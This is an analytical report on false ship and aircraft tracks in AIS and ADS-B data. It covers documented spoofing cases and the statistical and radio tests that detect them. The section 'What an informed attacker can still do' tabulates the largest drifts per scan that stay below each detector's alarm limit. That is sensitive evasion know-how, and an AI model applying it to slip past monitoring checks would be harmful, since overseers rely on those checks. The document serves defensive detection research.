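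On 4 and 5 February 2021, AIS data showed nine Swedish Navy ships on manoeuvres south of Karlskrona. The navy told the newspaper Dagens Nyheter that the positions were false. Global Fishing Watch's *Systematic Data Analysis Reveals False Vessel Tracks*, published later that year, describes a search for similar cases. The non-profit, which uses AIS and satellite images to monitor activity at sea, found a pattern in the Swedish messages that didn't occur in genuine ones, in technical data that a ship's chart display doesn't normally show. Its analysts haven't described the pattern in detail, which makes it harder for a forger to remove but also prevents outsiders from checking it.

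The analysts then searched their global archive and found the same pattern in the tracks of nearly 100 naval vessels, mostly American and European, between August 2020 and July 2021. Many tracks mixed genuine positions with suspect ones. Some showed events that would have been serious if real. Eleven warships from NATO countries and their allies seemed to enter Russian waters near Kaliningrad and Murmansk, or the disputed waters around Crimea. One of them, the American destroyer USS Roosevelt, appeared four nautical miles inside Russian territorial waters.

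Nobody has established how the false positions got into the data. Only shore stations reported them, although satellites also pick up AIS. The analysts had seen something similar with a group of yachts that appeared hundreds of miles out in the Atlantic. Shore antennas seemed to be receiving the yachts' signals, although such antennas usually have a range of about 60 miles. The yachts were in simulated races, and whoever ran the races had sent the invented positions over the internet to a public AIS site. Other data providers had then passed them on.

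The warship tracks may have entered in the same way. A receiver in Gdynia, Poland, reported a suspect position near Kiel, Germany, more than 300 miles away. But a transmitter near Gdynia could have broadcast that position by radio, and in other cases the receiver was close to the ship's supposed position. Several stations reported false positions, so a single dishonest contributor is not an obvious explanation. Satellites did not receive the messages, which makes an internet upload more likely, although satellites miss many messages in crowded waters.

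Users of tracking websites and customers of companies that resell the data were the most likely to rely on these tracks. Ships nearby would not have received the messages unless someone broadcast them by radio. There is no public evidence that any navy acted on these tracks.

Satellite images showed that the tracks were false. The European Space Agency's Sentinel-1 satellites take radar images of most places in Europe about every other day, even through cloud, and reliably detect ships longer than 50 metres. On 18 September 2020, AIS placed the American survey ship USNS Bruce C. Heezen in the North Sea. The radar image shows two fishing trawlers, 35 and 27 metres long, but not the 100-metre survey ship. AIS then showed the ship entering the Baltic on 23 September and approaching Norfolk, Virginia, four days later, which would have required crossing the Atlantic at roughly 40 knots. AIS also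 showed six British, Dutch and Belgian warships off Ireland, led by the aircraft carrier HMS Queen Elizabeth. An optical image showed that none of them was there, and photographs and news reports placed them in port elsewhere.

Global Fishing Watch confirmed false AIS positions for 15 ships from seven countries. In every flagged case with a matching satellite image, the ship was missing from the image. The analysts also checked the same ships when their AIS data looked normal, and each time the image showed a ship at its reported position. This second check showed that the satellites could detect these ships and that the AIS identities usually belonged to real vessels.

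More than 80 other ships remain suspected cases because no satellite passed over at the right time. If fewer than about 82 per cent of the flagged ships had false tracks, a random sample of 15 would have less than about a 5 per cent chance of containing only false ones (0.82¹⁵ ≈ 0.05). The actual sample depended on satellite timing and ship size, so this is only a rough guide, but it suggests that most of the suspected tracks were false too.

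In the most dangerous example, on 18 and 19 June 2021, AIS showed the British destroyer HMS Defender and the Dutch frigate HNLMS Evertsen sailing across the Black Sea from Odessa, in Ukraine, to the Russian naval base at Sevastopol, in occupied Crimea. Witnesses and a live webcam confirmed that both ships were still docked in Odessa. Four days later, Defender did sail past Crimea, going about 1.8 nautical miles into waters Russia claims. Russia says its forces fired warning shots and dropped bombs in the ship's path.

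Defender broadcast its true position during that passage, leaving a public record of its steady course. Global Fishing Watch argues that without this broadcast, a false track could have shown the ship much closer to shore or making threatening manoeuvres. Such a track could plausibly have misled the public. Russian forces, however, had ships and aircraft nearby and didn't need AIS to find the destroyer, and nothing links the false track of 18 June to their response on 23 June.

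The forger's identity and purpose are still unknown. The forger took care over the tracks, placing most of the false segments near ports and in busy waters, where warships tend to use AIS. The choice of ships doesn't clearly show which side was responsible. The apparent intrusions into Russian waters could have supported Russian complaints about NATO, but two of the suspected tracks showed Russian warships entering Ukrainian and Polish waters. The forger may also have been testing whether realistic tracks would be accepted, or trying to make people distrust AIS.

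### The phantom tanker "Khat Shekan"

In November 2026, MarineTraffic and some other tracking sites showed a loaded Iranian supertanker called Khat Shekan, Persian for "Line Breaker", apparently leaving the Persian Gulf. By 23 November, its signals placed it beyond the American warships blockading Iran's ports. gCaptain reported that it would have been the first tanker to get past them since the United States reimposed the blockade in July.

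The story was believable because a real tanker could have been attempting the voyage at the time. A few days earlier, FleetLeaks' *Iran Preparing to Break US Naval Blockade With 'Oil Tanker Caravan'* (2026) had relayed a claim by Iran's Fars news agency that Iran had loaded dozens of tankers at Kharg Island and would send them to challenge the blockade. Satellite images showed more than 14 tankers off the island, most with AIS switched off.

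It isn't clear whether someone broadcast the false signal by radio or submitted it over the internet. The ship did not appear on several other platforms, including Kpler and Starboard Maritime Intelligence, so the signal may have entered through only one network of receivers. But Kpler owns MarineTraffic, so the difference may instead come from how each service filters its data. A service that lists only ships with a registration record would leave out the Khat Shekan even if it had received the signal.

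Oil traders, journalists and companies that monitor sanctions use these sites. The U.S. Navy had ships and aircraft in the area, and there is no public sign that it searched for the tanker or changed its patrols. However, the risk was greater than usual because President Trump was threatening to sink any Iranian ship that tried to breach the blockade. In March, Chatham House's *Conflict in the Strait of Hormuz is spilling into the Indian Ocean* (2026) had warned that jamming, false identities and ships without AIS made navies more likely to misread the behaviour of commercial vessels.

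The tanker's records quickly showed that it was fake, as it had no IMO number and no record of any earlier voyage. According to FleetLeaks' *Spoofed AIS Tanker Signal Poses as Iranian Ship at Hormuz* (2026), its call sign belonged to the Stolt Bobcat, a chemical tanker that was in Tarragona, Spain, at the time. Satellite images showed no ship making the reported movements. The monitoring company TankerTrackers said the tanker "does not even exist", and MarineTraffic also concluded that the signal was spoofed.

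FleetLeaks lists another inconsistency, but it is less convincing because it is much easier to explain than the missing registration and the borrowed call sign. The destination field read "OIL TERMINAL", which matched a terminal in Nigeria, and the stated arrival time would have required the ship to get there from Iran within hours. But gCaptain gives the destination as Zhoushan, in China. Crews type destinations by hand, and software may match a vague name to the wrong port, so a real ship could appear to be making an impossible voyage.

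Accounts differ on whether the tanker first appeared on 21 or 22 November. Euronews' *Tracking site says Iranian tanker reportedly sailing through Strait of Hormuz* (2026) was already reporting on the morning of 22 November, Central European Time, that the tanker didn't exist. Experts therefore exposed the false track within about a day, and perhaps within hours. The track remained on display after they had publicly rejected it, and its signals later showed the tanker beyond the blockade.

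Several analysts suspected that Tehran was showing how easily it could complicate the monitoring of oil shipments. The tanker's name and Iran's repeated promise to break the blockade support that reading. Tehran could send this message even if the tanker did not exist, because the claim alone would attract attention. Hilotin's *Iran says tanker 'broke' blockade* describes an earlier dispute between the two governments, in July, over a similar claim that Washington said was untrue.

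Someone may instead have created the tanker to distract attention from real ones. Ships linked to Iran do use false AIS data to hide. ABC News' *What to know about 'ship spoofing' by Iran-linked vessel* (2026) reported signs of it in April, two days into an earlier blockade, when U.S. forces had already turned back several vessels. But smugglers normally need a false identity that passes a routine check, which is why some use the registration of a scrapped ship. The Khat Shekan would have failed the simplest check, and a single fake ship would do little to hide a convoy.

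SkyTruth's *Analysis Shows Intercepted Oil Tanker Demonstrated Spoofing Activity* (2026) describes a real tanker whose false position hid where it was loading cargo. Its AIS signal suggested that it drifted off Guyana for more than a month in late 2025, but a satellite image taken during that time showed it at an oil terminal in Venezuela.

A prankster or an opponent of Iran could also have invented the Khat Shekan. No published evidence identifies the source, and Iran's foreign ministry did not immediately respond to questions. The careless details fit a political message or a prank better than a serious attempt to move oil.

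### False aircraft in ADS-B feeds

A recent case of disguise by an aircraft is better documented than recent cases involving ships, because the aircraft was real and repeated the deception many times. In February 2026, NDTV carried a Reuters investigation into a large Chinese military drone that had flown over the South China Sea while posing as other aircraft. Reuters found at least 23 such flights since August 2025 in Flightradar24 tracking data.

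The false data came by radio from the drone's own transponder. Every aircraft has a 24-bit address, a code that tracking sites use to look up its registration. The drone transmitted addresses that belonged to other aircraft, most often an Ilyushin-62 cargo plane from Belarus. Flightradar24 therefore showed the drone in roughly the right place but labelled it as the wrong aircraft. On a flight that began on 5 August 2025, the drone first used the address of a British Typhoon fighter, then used three more identities in about 20 minutes.

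The public saw these tracks, and air traffic controllers and military receivers in range could have picked up the same signals. The analysts and diplomats Reuters interviewed thought the disguise was unlikely to fool controllers or military radar completely, but that it could waste time in a conflict or provide material for propaganda. A long-endurance drone flies much more slowly than a Typhoon, so simply comparing the track's speed with its reported aircraft type would raise doubts.

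The call sign YILO4200, used on all 23 flights, also exposed the drone. Amelia Smith, who tracks flights online, had linked the call sign to the Wing Loong 2, a Chinese drone similar to the American Reaper. The drone often flew star or hourglass patterns for hours, which is typical of surveillance aircraft but not cargo planes. On 18 November, the real Ilyushin took off near Belarus for Tehran while the drone was using its identity over the South China Sea.

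Ian Petchenik, Flightradar24's communications director, didn't think the addresses were a programming mistake, and the switch between four identities in one flight supports his view. The security analyst Alexander Neill pointed out that the flight paths, when laid over a map of Taiwan, pass over many military sites, and considered the flights a rehearsal. But 23 long, winding paths would cross important sites on most heavily defended islands, so the overlap is weak evidence of a rehearsal. The consistent call sign makes it hard to tell whether the operators wanted to hide the drone, test how observers would react, or be noticed. China's defence ministry did not answer Reuters' questions.

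China has made a similar accusation. Liu reported in the South China Morning Post that Beijing had earlier complained that U.S. Air Force planes used false identities, including those of civilian aircraft, at least 100 times in a year. If both accusations are true, air defence crews in the region can't safely assume that a civilian address means a civilian aircraft, which could put real airliners in danger.

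A second case occurred in late January 2026, when the public site ADS-B Exchange showed the presidential Boeing 747 drawing a caricature of Vice President J.D. Vance over Florida, under the call sign VANCE1. Know Your Meme places the drawing above President Trump's Mar-a-Lago estate. No aircraft made this flight, as Fan (2026) explained in *A fake Air Force One seemed to appear over the United States*.

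The prankster probably uploaded the track over the internet. In *Somebody used spoofed ADSB signals to raster the meme of JD Vance*, a forum thread started by the user wubin, commenters noted that the aircraft was missing from several other tracking sites. Many volunteers send their data to more than one site, and several receivers in that part of Florida should have picked up a real broadcast. The thread is an informal source, but anyone could check the other sites at the time.

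The reported track also showed a 747 flying at 80 knots at 50,000 feet, so a simple limit on speed and altitude would have caught it even without the drawing. According to one commenter, ADS-B Exchange blocked access to the histories of the aircraft codes involved after a second picture began to appear the next day. There is no public evidence that a pilot or controller mistook the drawing for traffic, and nobody has publicly identified who made it.

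A less conspicuous track could get past those limits. In *Bogus tracks GL7T D-AGLO 3C5D8F*, a thread on ADS-B Exchange's forum, a user described a business jet that the site showed flying from Munich to Algiers on 4 February 2026. The track's last position almost exactly matched the last airborne position of another aircraft two days earlier, so the user suspected the track was copied. A copied track would have a believable speed, height and route. The user identified this one as false from a live video of the Munich runway, which showed no such jet taking off.

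It isn't clear that anyone meant to deceive, since a faulty receiver that replayed old data under the wrong code might produce the same result. Official equipment can also create false targets. A commenter in wubin's thread described some near New York that came from a U.S. government service that rebroadcasts radar tracks to pilots. The service had apparently mishandled the difference between true and magnetic north, so that, as seen from the radar, the targets appeared about 13 degrees away from the real aircraft.

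### Suter and the raid on Syria

The cases so far concern public data. The best-known claim about false data inside an air defence network involves Suter, an American program for attacking enemy networks. The trade magazine Aviation Week described three versions. The first let operators see what enemy radar crews could see, and the second let them take control of the network and direct its sensors. The third, which the Air Force reportedly tested in the summer of 2006, could break into the links between a network and mobile missile launchers. BAE Systems reportedly developed the program under Big Safari, a secretive Air Force unit.

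On 6 September 2007, Israeli F-15s and F-16s, which are not stealthy, bombed a building in eastern Syria, and Syrian air defences failed to stop them. Within weeks, Aviation Week and the technology site The Register cited unnamed American sources in reporting that Israel might have used something similar to Suter.

In the reported method, an attacking aircraft precisely locates the network's antennas and beams in data that can include false targets or commands. If the method worked, the attacker would gain control of a trusted component, and the network's own displays would show crews false information. A crew might see a normal, empty sky while a radar pointed in the wrong direction.

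In April 2008, U.S. officials said the building had been a nuclear reactor, and in March 2018 Israel acknowledged carrying out the strike. But neither government appears to have publicly confirmed that there was a network attack or that Israel had Suter or a similar program.

| Claim | Basis |
|---|---|
| Israel bombed the site on 6 September 2007 | Israel acknowledged it in 2018 |
| The building was a nuclear reactor | U.S. officials said so in 2008; Syria denied it |
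| Suter could watch or control enemy radar networks | Trade press |
| Israel used a similar method against Syria | Trade press, from unnamed sources |
| False targets appeared on Syrian screens | No public evidence |

The failure to intercept the aircraft is weak evidence for a network attack because it has several simpler explanations. Israel could have jammed the radars, flown low or used gaps in their coverage. Aviation Week itself later reported that the raid began with electronic attack and bombs against a radar site near the Turkish border. Such an attack could have opened a route without putting false data into the network.

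Attackers can also combine these methods, so evidence of bombing or jamming doesn't rule out a network attack. The unnamed sources may have known about a network attack, or they may have inferred one from what they knew of Suter. If they inferred it, their reports add little to the fact that the aircraft got through. Recordings from the Syrian network, if they exist, could settle the matter by showing whether its radars were off, jammed or apparently working normally.

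### Decoys and false emissions in Ukraine

In Ukraine, soldiers on both sides deceive enemy sensors with much simpler equipment. *Deception in Mass Autonomous Warfare* (Maurin, 2026) describes a false radio call that changed what Russian soldiers did. On the night of 5 January 2025, Maurin was in a command post at Pokrovsk. Ukrainian soldiers were due to occupy a trench at nearby Kotlyne the next day, but the Ukrainian side did not know who held it. Maurin pretended to be in the trench and called for help on a channel that Russian forces were intercepting.

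Two minutes later, a Ukrainian drone's thermal camera showed two soldiers coming out of a bunker with an unarmed person, probably a prisoner, and starting to search the trench. Maurin concluded that the Russians had intercepted the call and sent the soldiers to check. Their reaction revealed that the Russians held the trench.

The timing strongly suggests that the call caused the search, although Maurin is the only source and the soldiers could have been starting a routine patrol. Human listeners relied on the false message. Maurin calls the effect of such deception on automated classifiers "my proposal, not an observed result". Maurin also has a commercial interest in the idea, having founded a company that makes decoys which imitate military signals.

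Russian decoy drones come close to spoofing a track. Since 2024, Russia has mixed unarmed Gerbera and Parodiya drones with armed Shahed-type drones in its attacks. Each decoy is made of foam or wood and carries a Luneburg lens, which reflects radar energy strongly back towards its source and makes the decoy look similar to an armed drone on radar. The echo is genuine and comes from a real object at its true position, and the only error is the conclusion that the object is dangerous. A second radar would therefore confirm the track, and encryption would make no difference.

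Ukrainian air defence crews rely on those tracks to allocate interceptors. Maurin cites media reports that about half of the drones in a typical attack are decoys. Suppose 50 armed drones and 50 decoys approach a city that has 60 interceptors, and every interceptor hits its target. A crew that could tell armed drones from decoys would destroy all 50 armed drones, while a crew choosing targets at random would destroy about 30 and about 20 would reach the city.

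Shooting down the decoys is also expensive for the defender. Each decoy costs less than $10,000, while a Western surface-to-air missile costs from several hundred thousand dollars to several million. A defender who fires a $1 million missile at a decoy spends at least 100 times as much as the attacker. Maurin attributes Ukraine's development of cheaper interceptors partly to this imbalance. The Sting interceptor drone costs about $2,500, so using two against a $10,000 decoy would cost the defender half as much as the attacker. Ukraine now makes its own long-range decoy, the Spectr, to exhaust Russian air defences in the same way.

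Once a decoy has landed, its wreckage shows what it was, and crews can learn to recognise the type. Maurin accepts that a classifier trained on confirmed examples will label a known decoy correctly, so the decoy's advantage may not last. But a crew that ignores everything resembling a decoy would be vulnerable if the attacker put warheads in some decoys. The safest response may still be to shoot at drones that could be either armed or decoys with the cheapest interceptor available.

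It is not publicly known how often crews fire at decoys because software ranked them highly, because a person misidentified them, or because nobody was willing to risk letting a real weapon through. Better classification would help in the first two cases, but the third requires more or cheaper interceptors.

### What each case establishes

Evidence that false data appeared on a website doesn't show that the data entered a military system, and a military system can receive a false report without anyone acting on it. The table grades each case separately on these points.

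| Case | False data in a public feed | False data in a military system | Changed a decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warship tracks, 2020–21 | Confirmed for 15 ships, suspected for more than 80 | No public evidence | No public evidence |
| Khat Shekan | Confirmed | No public evidence | No known military decision |
| Chinese drone | Strong evidence, from 23 flights | Possible, since military receivers could hear it | No public evidence |
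| VANCE1 | Confirmed | No public evidence | The website blocked the tracks |
| Suter and Syria | Does not apply | Trade-press claim, unconfirmed | Unknown |
| False radio call at Kotlyne | Does not apply | Reached enemy listeners, by one participant's account | Probably, within two minutes |
| Russian decoy drones | Does not apply | Yes, as real radar echoes with a misleading appearance | Yes, in the use and design of interceptors; the role of automated ranking is unknown |

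No case in the table is publicly known to include the whole sequence of an enemy putting a false digital track into a military fusion system, software ranking it highly, and a commander acting on it. The 1979 NORAD warning and the alerts at Reagan airport changed what crews did, but the NORAD warning was an accident, and U.S. government equipment probably caused the airport alerts.

The pattern partly reflects who can see the data. Any analyst can compare MarineTraffic's record of a false ship with satellite images, but only a navy can examine the record of a false track on its own warship's display. The absence of a public case is therefore much weaker evidence about military networks than about public feeds.

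Clumsy forgeries are also overrepresented in the public cases. Analysts noticed the Khat Shekan because it had no registration, and VANCE1 was obvious because its track was a drawing. The warship tracks were more carefully made, and the search that found nearly 100 of them depended on a technical flaw they shared. A forger who avoided that flaw and chose ships too small for the satellites to detect reliably could have escaped the same search.

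## Tests that detect spoofed tracks

Satellite images exposed the false warship tracks, but an operator who has to decide about a new track can't wait days for an image. Kessler and Zorri point out that a forgery can work even if it wouldn't survive close study. It may only need to cause confusion for an hour. A practical system therefore runs quick tests that need few resources on every report and keeps the slower, more demanding ones for the tracks that matter most.

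### Format and identity

A computer can check a report's format and identity in milliseconds. It can reject malformed records and check whether a ship's nine-digit radio identifier starts with a real country code, whether it is registered, and whether another ship is using it at the same time. Kessler and Zorri suggest that AI could do this, for instance by noticing that the identifier's owner is transmitting 20,000 kilometres away, although an ordinary database search would find the same thing.

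Checks like these would have caught the Khat Shekan, but they fail when a forger uses the identity of a real ship that isn't transmitting. Warships are convenient for this because the rules exempt them from broadcasting AIS, so there is usually no second signal to contradict the false one.

Two ships with the same identifier don't prove an attack, since crews misconfigure transponders and owners reuse old ones. Tracking software may then join the two ships' positions into one track that leaps back and forth. Park, Cho and Son (2026), in *AIS-Based Maritime GNSS RFI Monitoring*, addressed this problem in about 966 million AIS messages from Korean coastal waters. Their software separates the positions into two believable tracks. If no other ship nearby shows the same pattern, it treats the case as a shared identifier and discards the data. This works for finding interference, which normally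 affects several ships, but it would also discard a lone false ship that used a real ship's identity. The researchers acknowledge that AIS data alone can't distinguish such a false ship from an innocently shared identifier.

### Physical plausibility

The next simplest tests compare a report with the map and with earlier reports from the same ship. *She Spoofed Sea Ships by the Sea Shore* (Raymaker, Von Brock and colleagues, 2026), the study of 367,000 vessels that RNTF summarised, used three. A position fails if it is on land, implies a speed above 60 knots, or is more than 5 kilometres from where a Kalman filter predicted the ship would be.

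The 5-kilometre limit is generous because reflected signals near the coast, timing errors and solar storms can shift an unspoofed position by hundreds of metres. The researchers judged that a limit of 1 or 2 kilometres would mostly add false alarms. Even at 5 kilometres, 36.1 per cent of ships exceeded the limit at least once in the raw data, so a single failure is weak evidence of spoofing. The software records an episode only when at least 70 per cent of a ship's reports over 30 minutes fail one of the tests, so detection takes half an hour. It also misses small errors, and a ship 1 kilometre out of position in a narrow strait could run aground.

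A track can also be too regular. Kessler and Zorri regard a speed that never changes as a warning sign, because no ship at sea holds exactly the same speed for long. They note that the false track of HMS Defender from Odessa to Sevastopol was remarkably straight. Careful forgers avoid such signs, and a replay of a real voyage passes every plausibility test. To find a replay, analysts have to search the archive for an identical track.

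Aircraft data needs a second check after the speed test because volunteers' receivers keep imperfect time. A clock error can make an aircraft seem to cover the distance between two reports impossibly fast, even though both positions lie on its real path. In *Track-Consistency-Based GNSS RFI Monitoring Using Crowdsourced ADS-B Sensor Networks*, Park, Lee and Son (2026) searched 607 million ADS-B reports from Northeast Asia for apparent speeds above 650 metres per second. They then checked whether each suspect position was out of line with the positions around it, which removed more than 93 per cent of the suspects.

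The researchers grouped the remaining anomalies by place and time, and required at least two aircraft in each group. They found no groups in the four weeks before an official warning about unreliable GPS near Incheon in South Korea, 250 during the five-week warning and 19 in the four weeks after it. An earlier method that didn't check the surrounding positions found 56, 47 and 30 groups in the same periods, so it hardly responded to the interference. The warning gives only approximate dates and doesn't confirm that interference caused each group.

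During the warning period, the aircraft's own accuracy and integrity scores were high for more than 99 per cent of the confirmed anomalies. A filter that accepted any report with good scores would have let nearly all of them through.

### Ships that jump together

One spoofing transmitter may give many ships the same false position. *SeaSpoofFinder* (Winkel, Willems and colleagues, February 2026) describes a stricter test based on this pattern. It uses AIS reports that a network of land stations, each with a typical range of about 200 kilometres, collected from mid-December 2025 to mid-February 2026.

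Their software first looks for ships that jump too far and too fast. It leaves out placeholder identifiers and jumps that run almost exactly north–south or east–west, since such jumps may come from an error in one coordinate. It then requires at least two ships to have jumped from the same area, typically within 10 kilometres of each other, to almost the same point, typically within 10 metres.

The SeaSpoofFinder software found repeated patterns around Kaliningrad, St Petersburg, Murmansk and the Black Sea. Ships in the Israeli harbour of Haifa appeared to be near an airport in Jordan. On 26 and 27 December, it also flagged vessels in Moscow, which were probably on the river. In several places, multiple ships seemed to follow the same smooth circle. Real ships off Haifa also moved in circles, perhaps while fishing, but those circles were irregular and each was usually made by a single vessel.

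The method also produced what appear to be false detections every day around Amsterdam, where some ships' reported positions briefly jumped as far away as Africa. Elsewhere, a ship's reported position sometimes returned abruptly to the port it had left. The second stage removes these returns when they affect only one ship, but several ships returning to the same port meet the test for spoofing. Winkel and colleagues describe their findings as hypotheses and give no error rate, which would require knowing where the ships really were.

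By design, the two-ship rule excludes a lone phantom such as the Khat Shekan. The software also processes data in batches of one or three days, so it is better suited to mapping where AIS is unreliable than to judging a track that has just appeared.

### Adding up evidence over several scans

An attacker can avoid jumps by adding error gradually. For example, a tracker might follow a ship in two directions, east–west and north–south, with an innovation that normally has a standard deviation of 100 metres in each. The tracker moves its estimate halfway towards each new report (a gain of 0.5). An attacker who controls the reports adds an error that grows by 75 metres per scan. The false reports settle an average of 150 metres ahead of the prediction, because at that distance each correction averages 75 metres, which matches the growth in the error.

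This offset adds (150/100)², or 2.25, to d², the squared innovation that the association gate tests. For measurements in two directions, d² normally averages 2, so the offset raises that average to 4.25. The gate's 99 per cent limit is 9.21, so about nine in ten reports still pass. The tracker discards the rest as stray measurements and continues the track. After 40 scans, the track is about 3 kilometres from the ship.

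Adding up d² over several scans makes the drift easier to detect. Over ten scans, the sum should average 20, but the drift raises the average to 42.5. With the drift, the sum exceeds the 99 per cent limit of 37.6 about 64 per cent of the time. If the sensor reports every ten seconds, ten scans take 100 seconds, during which the track moves roughly 700 metres from the ship. The sum has to include reports that the gate rejected, or it will leave out the largest values.

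Squaring the innovations also discards their direction. Random errors mostly cancel when averaged, but a drift remains because it shifts every innovation the same way. The average of ten innovations should have a standard deviation of only about 32 metres in each direction, so a steady 150-metre shift stands out. With the same 1 per cent false alarm rate, a test on this average would catch the drift more than 95 per cent of the time. The disadvantage is that a misaligned radar or a slowly turning ship also produces innovations that are all shifted in one direction.

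With a cumulative sum (CUSUM) test, engineers don't have to choose a fixed number of scans. At each scan, the test adds the new d² to a running total and subtracts an allowance, resetting the total to zero if it would become negative. With an allowance of 3, normal data tends to pull the total back towards zero, while the drift in the example raises it by an average of 1.25 per scan. A slower drift takes longer to reach the alarm level, and if it adds less than 1 to d² on average, the total has no steady tendency to rise.

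### What an informed attacker can still do

*False Data-Injection Attack Detection in Cyber-Physical Systems* (2025) acknowledges that some attacks will be too small for any detector to catch, so it aims to limit the damage they can do.

In the drift example, the attacker's reports contained the usual random errors, which sometimes pushed them over the limit. An attacker who knows the tracker's model and can read its predictions doesn't have that problem, because every false report can be placed exactly where it will pass. For the same tracker, the largest drifts that never trigger an alarm are:

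| Test, with a 99 per cent limit | Largest steady offset | Largest drift per scan |
|---|---|---|
| d² in a single scan | 303 m | 152 m |
| Sum of d² over 10 scans | 194 m | 97 m |
| Sum of d² over 100 scans | 158 m | 79 m |
| Average innovation over 10 scans | 96 m | 48 m |
| Average innovation over 100 scans | 30 m | 15 m |

Each test limits the drift per scan but not the total. *Relaxing Integrity Requirements for Attack-Resilient Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017) measures vulnerability mainly by whether an undetected attacker can make the error grow without limit. These tests allow that unless something outside the attacker's control interrupts the drift. If a trustworthy radar gives the ship's position every ten scans, an attacker facing the ten-scan sum can move the track less than a kilometre before the track and the radar disagree.

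Combining tests also helps. *Model-based Randomness Monitor for Stealthy Sensor Attacks* (2020) adds a check that the innovations vary randomly, so an attacker can't keep them all on one side. The attacker then does best by introducing the largest possible errors in some scans and small errors in the opposite direction in the rest. If half the innovations in the example had to point backwards, the largest drift under the ten-scan sum would fall from 97 metres to about 69.

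Staying just below the limit is also harder for an attacker with a CUSUM than with a test that looks at one scan. According to *Characterization of Model-Based Detectors for CPS Sensor Faults/Attacks* (2017), to know the current total, the attacker would need every observation since the detector started. However, someone inside the system might have that history.

Attackers can also exploit alarms that operators expect and ignore. A 99 per cent limit produces one false alarm in 100 tests, so an attacker can trigger alarms at that rate without changing the total. *Tuning Windowed Chi-Squared Detectors for Sensor Attacks* (2017) warns that such attacks can cause arbitrarily large errors unless engineers add other tests. An alarm records that a measurement crossed the limit but not whether it did so by a metre or by 10 kilometres. A tracker that discards anything outside the gate avoids the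 largest errors. In systems that continue to use the data, the error has no absolute limit, so *On Reachable Sets of Hidden CPS Sensor Attacks* (2017) calculates the region in which it will stay with a chosen probability.

Most of this theory assumes an attacker with perfect knowledge. Few attackers would have it, but they may not need it. In *Stealthy False Data Injection Attack on Unmanned Aerial Vehicles with Partial Knowledge*, Mughal, Ismail and Rizvi diverted a real drone from its path while the innovations stayed close to zero.

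### A believable path that belongs to something else

A machine-learning detector replaces the tracker's simple model of motion with one learned from thousands of genuine tracks, and flags any path that looks unlike them. Fang, Blum and colleagues (2025) point out in *Cyber Security of Sensor Systems for State Sequence Estimation* that if an attacker replaces a ship's path with one that another ship could have taken, the detector accepts it because the false path looks normal.

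One test checks each sensor against the path of the particular object being tracked. Software uses data it has already accepted to predict what an uncompromised sensor should report next. It rejects a reading if the difference from the prediction falls outside the range that contained 99.9 per cent of such differences in clean training data.

The researchers tested this with simulated car journeys and up to 50 sensors. In the hardest case, 40 of the 50 sensors reported the paths of other journeys. The combined estimate had the same error, to two decimal places, as an ideal system given a list of the sensors under attack. The method could succeed even though most of the sensors reported false paths, because it doesn't rely on a majority vote.

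An attacker who knows about the check can place every false reading just inside the permitted range. With 40 sensors attacked, this made the error almost four times as large as the ideal system's. Fang and colleagues therefore added a second check, which counts how many sensors report the same difference from the prediction. Ordinary errors should be spread out, so if too many readings cluster at the edge of the range, the software removes the excess. This brought the error back to the ideal system's level.

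In the calculated worst-case attack on both checks together, stricter settings kept the error within twice the ideal even when the attacker controlled 40 sensors. But those settings also reject many honest readings, and they raised the error to as much as 1.8 times the ideal when there was no attack. Engineers have to decide how much accuracy to give up in normal operation for protection they may rarely need.

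The results are encouraging, but the test conditions were favourable. The simulation tracked one coordinate and took 1,000 readings per second, so the car barely moved between readings and the software could predict the next one precisely. A ship's radar that updates every few seconds would give much less precise predictions, and few military tracks draw on 50 sensors. The researchers had no suitable real data. They report errors in the final estimate, but not how often the checks missed an attack or rejected an uncompromised sensor.

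### Where the signal came from

A forger can put any position in a message, but disguising where the radio signal came from is much harder. A station with a directional antenna can measure the signal's bearing from a single message. If a message places a ship at sea but the signal comes from inland, the reported position is false. A one-degree error in the bearing amounts to about 1.7 kilometres at a distance of 100 kilometres. The test also misses a transmitter that lies in the same direction as the reported position.

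Several receivers can instead locate a transmitter by comparing when its message reaches each of them, a method called multilateration. Radio waves travel about 300 metres in a microsecond, so if a message reaches one receiver ten microseconds before another, the transmitter is 3 kilometres closer to the first. Each pair of receivers narrows the transmitter's position to a curve, or a curved surface in three dimensions, and with enough receivers these meet at one point. Locating an aircraft in three dimensions normally takes four receivers, and *Towards Security-Optimized Placement of ADS-B Sensors* (2022) cites a finding that only 44 per cent of ADS-B messages in central Europe reach that many.

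In *Detecting Malicious ADS-B Transmitters Using a Low-Bandwidth Sensor Network* (2015), Monteiro, Barreto and colleagues showed how cheap receivers might detect spoofed tracks. Precise systems need a fast network because they send a recording of the radio signal to a central computer. The cheap receivers decode the message first and send only its 112 bits and a time stamp, which reduces the data by more than 99 per cent. But decoding takes a slightly different time at each receiver. A standard deviation of one microsecond at each one produces an error of about 424 metres in the difference between the transmitter's distances to two receivers.

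In the paper's simulation, five receivers covered a square 200 kilometres across. After smoothing over many messages, the average position error stayed below a kilometre as long as the timing varied by no more than about 19 microseconds. That is accurate enough to expose a transmitter tens of kilometres from the aircraft it imitates. However, accuracy fell quickly outside the square, the simulation assumed perfectly synchronised clocks, and the paper gives no rates for missed attacks or false alarms.

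Checking an aircraft's reported position takes fewer receivers than locating its transmitter. If the reported positions are true, the difference in the signal's arrival time between any two receivers should change predictably as the aircraft flies. In *Scaling the Timing-Based Detection of Anomalies in Real-World Aircraft Trajectories*, Baege, Schaller and colleagues describe a test they built on this principle for the OpenSky Network, a volunteer network of ADS-B receivers. The test needs receivers whose clocks keep steady time, so the researchers used only one precise type. The clocks don't have to be synchronized, because a constant offset between two clocks doesn't affect how the difference in arrival times changes.

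They ran the test on data from central Europe from July 2022 to February 2023 and found no clear evidence of widespread malicious spoofing. To measure the test's accuracy, they altered about 1 per cent of the flights in a sample to imitate two kinds of attack.

For the first, they changed the arrival times to match a stationary transmitter pretending to be a moving aircraft. The test caught 81.28 per cent of these, and 97.10 per cent of those with more than 1,000 messages. It also flagged 0.08 per cent of unaltered flights, though some of those flagged had real faults. The detection rate covers only flights that at least two good receivers picked up. It falls to about 73 per cent if the altered flights that the network couldn't check are included.

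The second attack imitated satellite navigation spoofing that turned an aircraft 20 degrees off course while its broadcasts showed it flying straight. The test caught only 47.95 per cent of these attacks, with false alarms on about 0.01 per cent of flights. The aircraft's true and claimed positions start together and separate gradually, so the timing differences are much smaller than with a stationary transmitter.

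An hour of data took about five minutes to process, so most of the delay comes from collecting messages. An aircraft that broadcasts its position twice a second needs more than eight minutes to send 1,000 messages. That is too long for a crew facing an urgent threat, but short enough for air traffic control to notice a phantom early in its flight.

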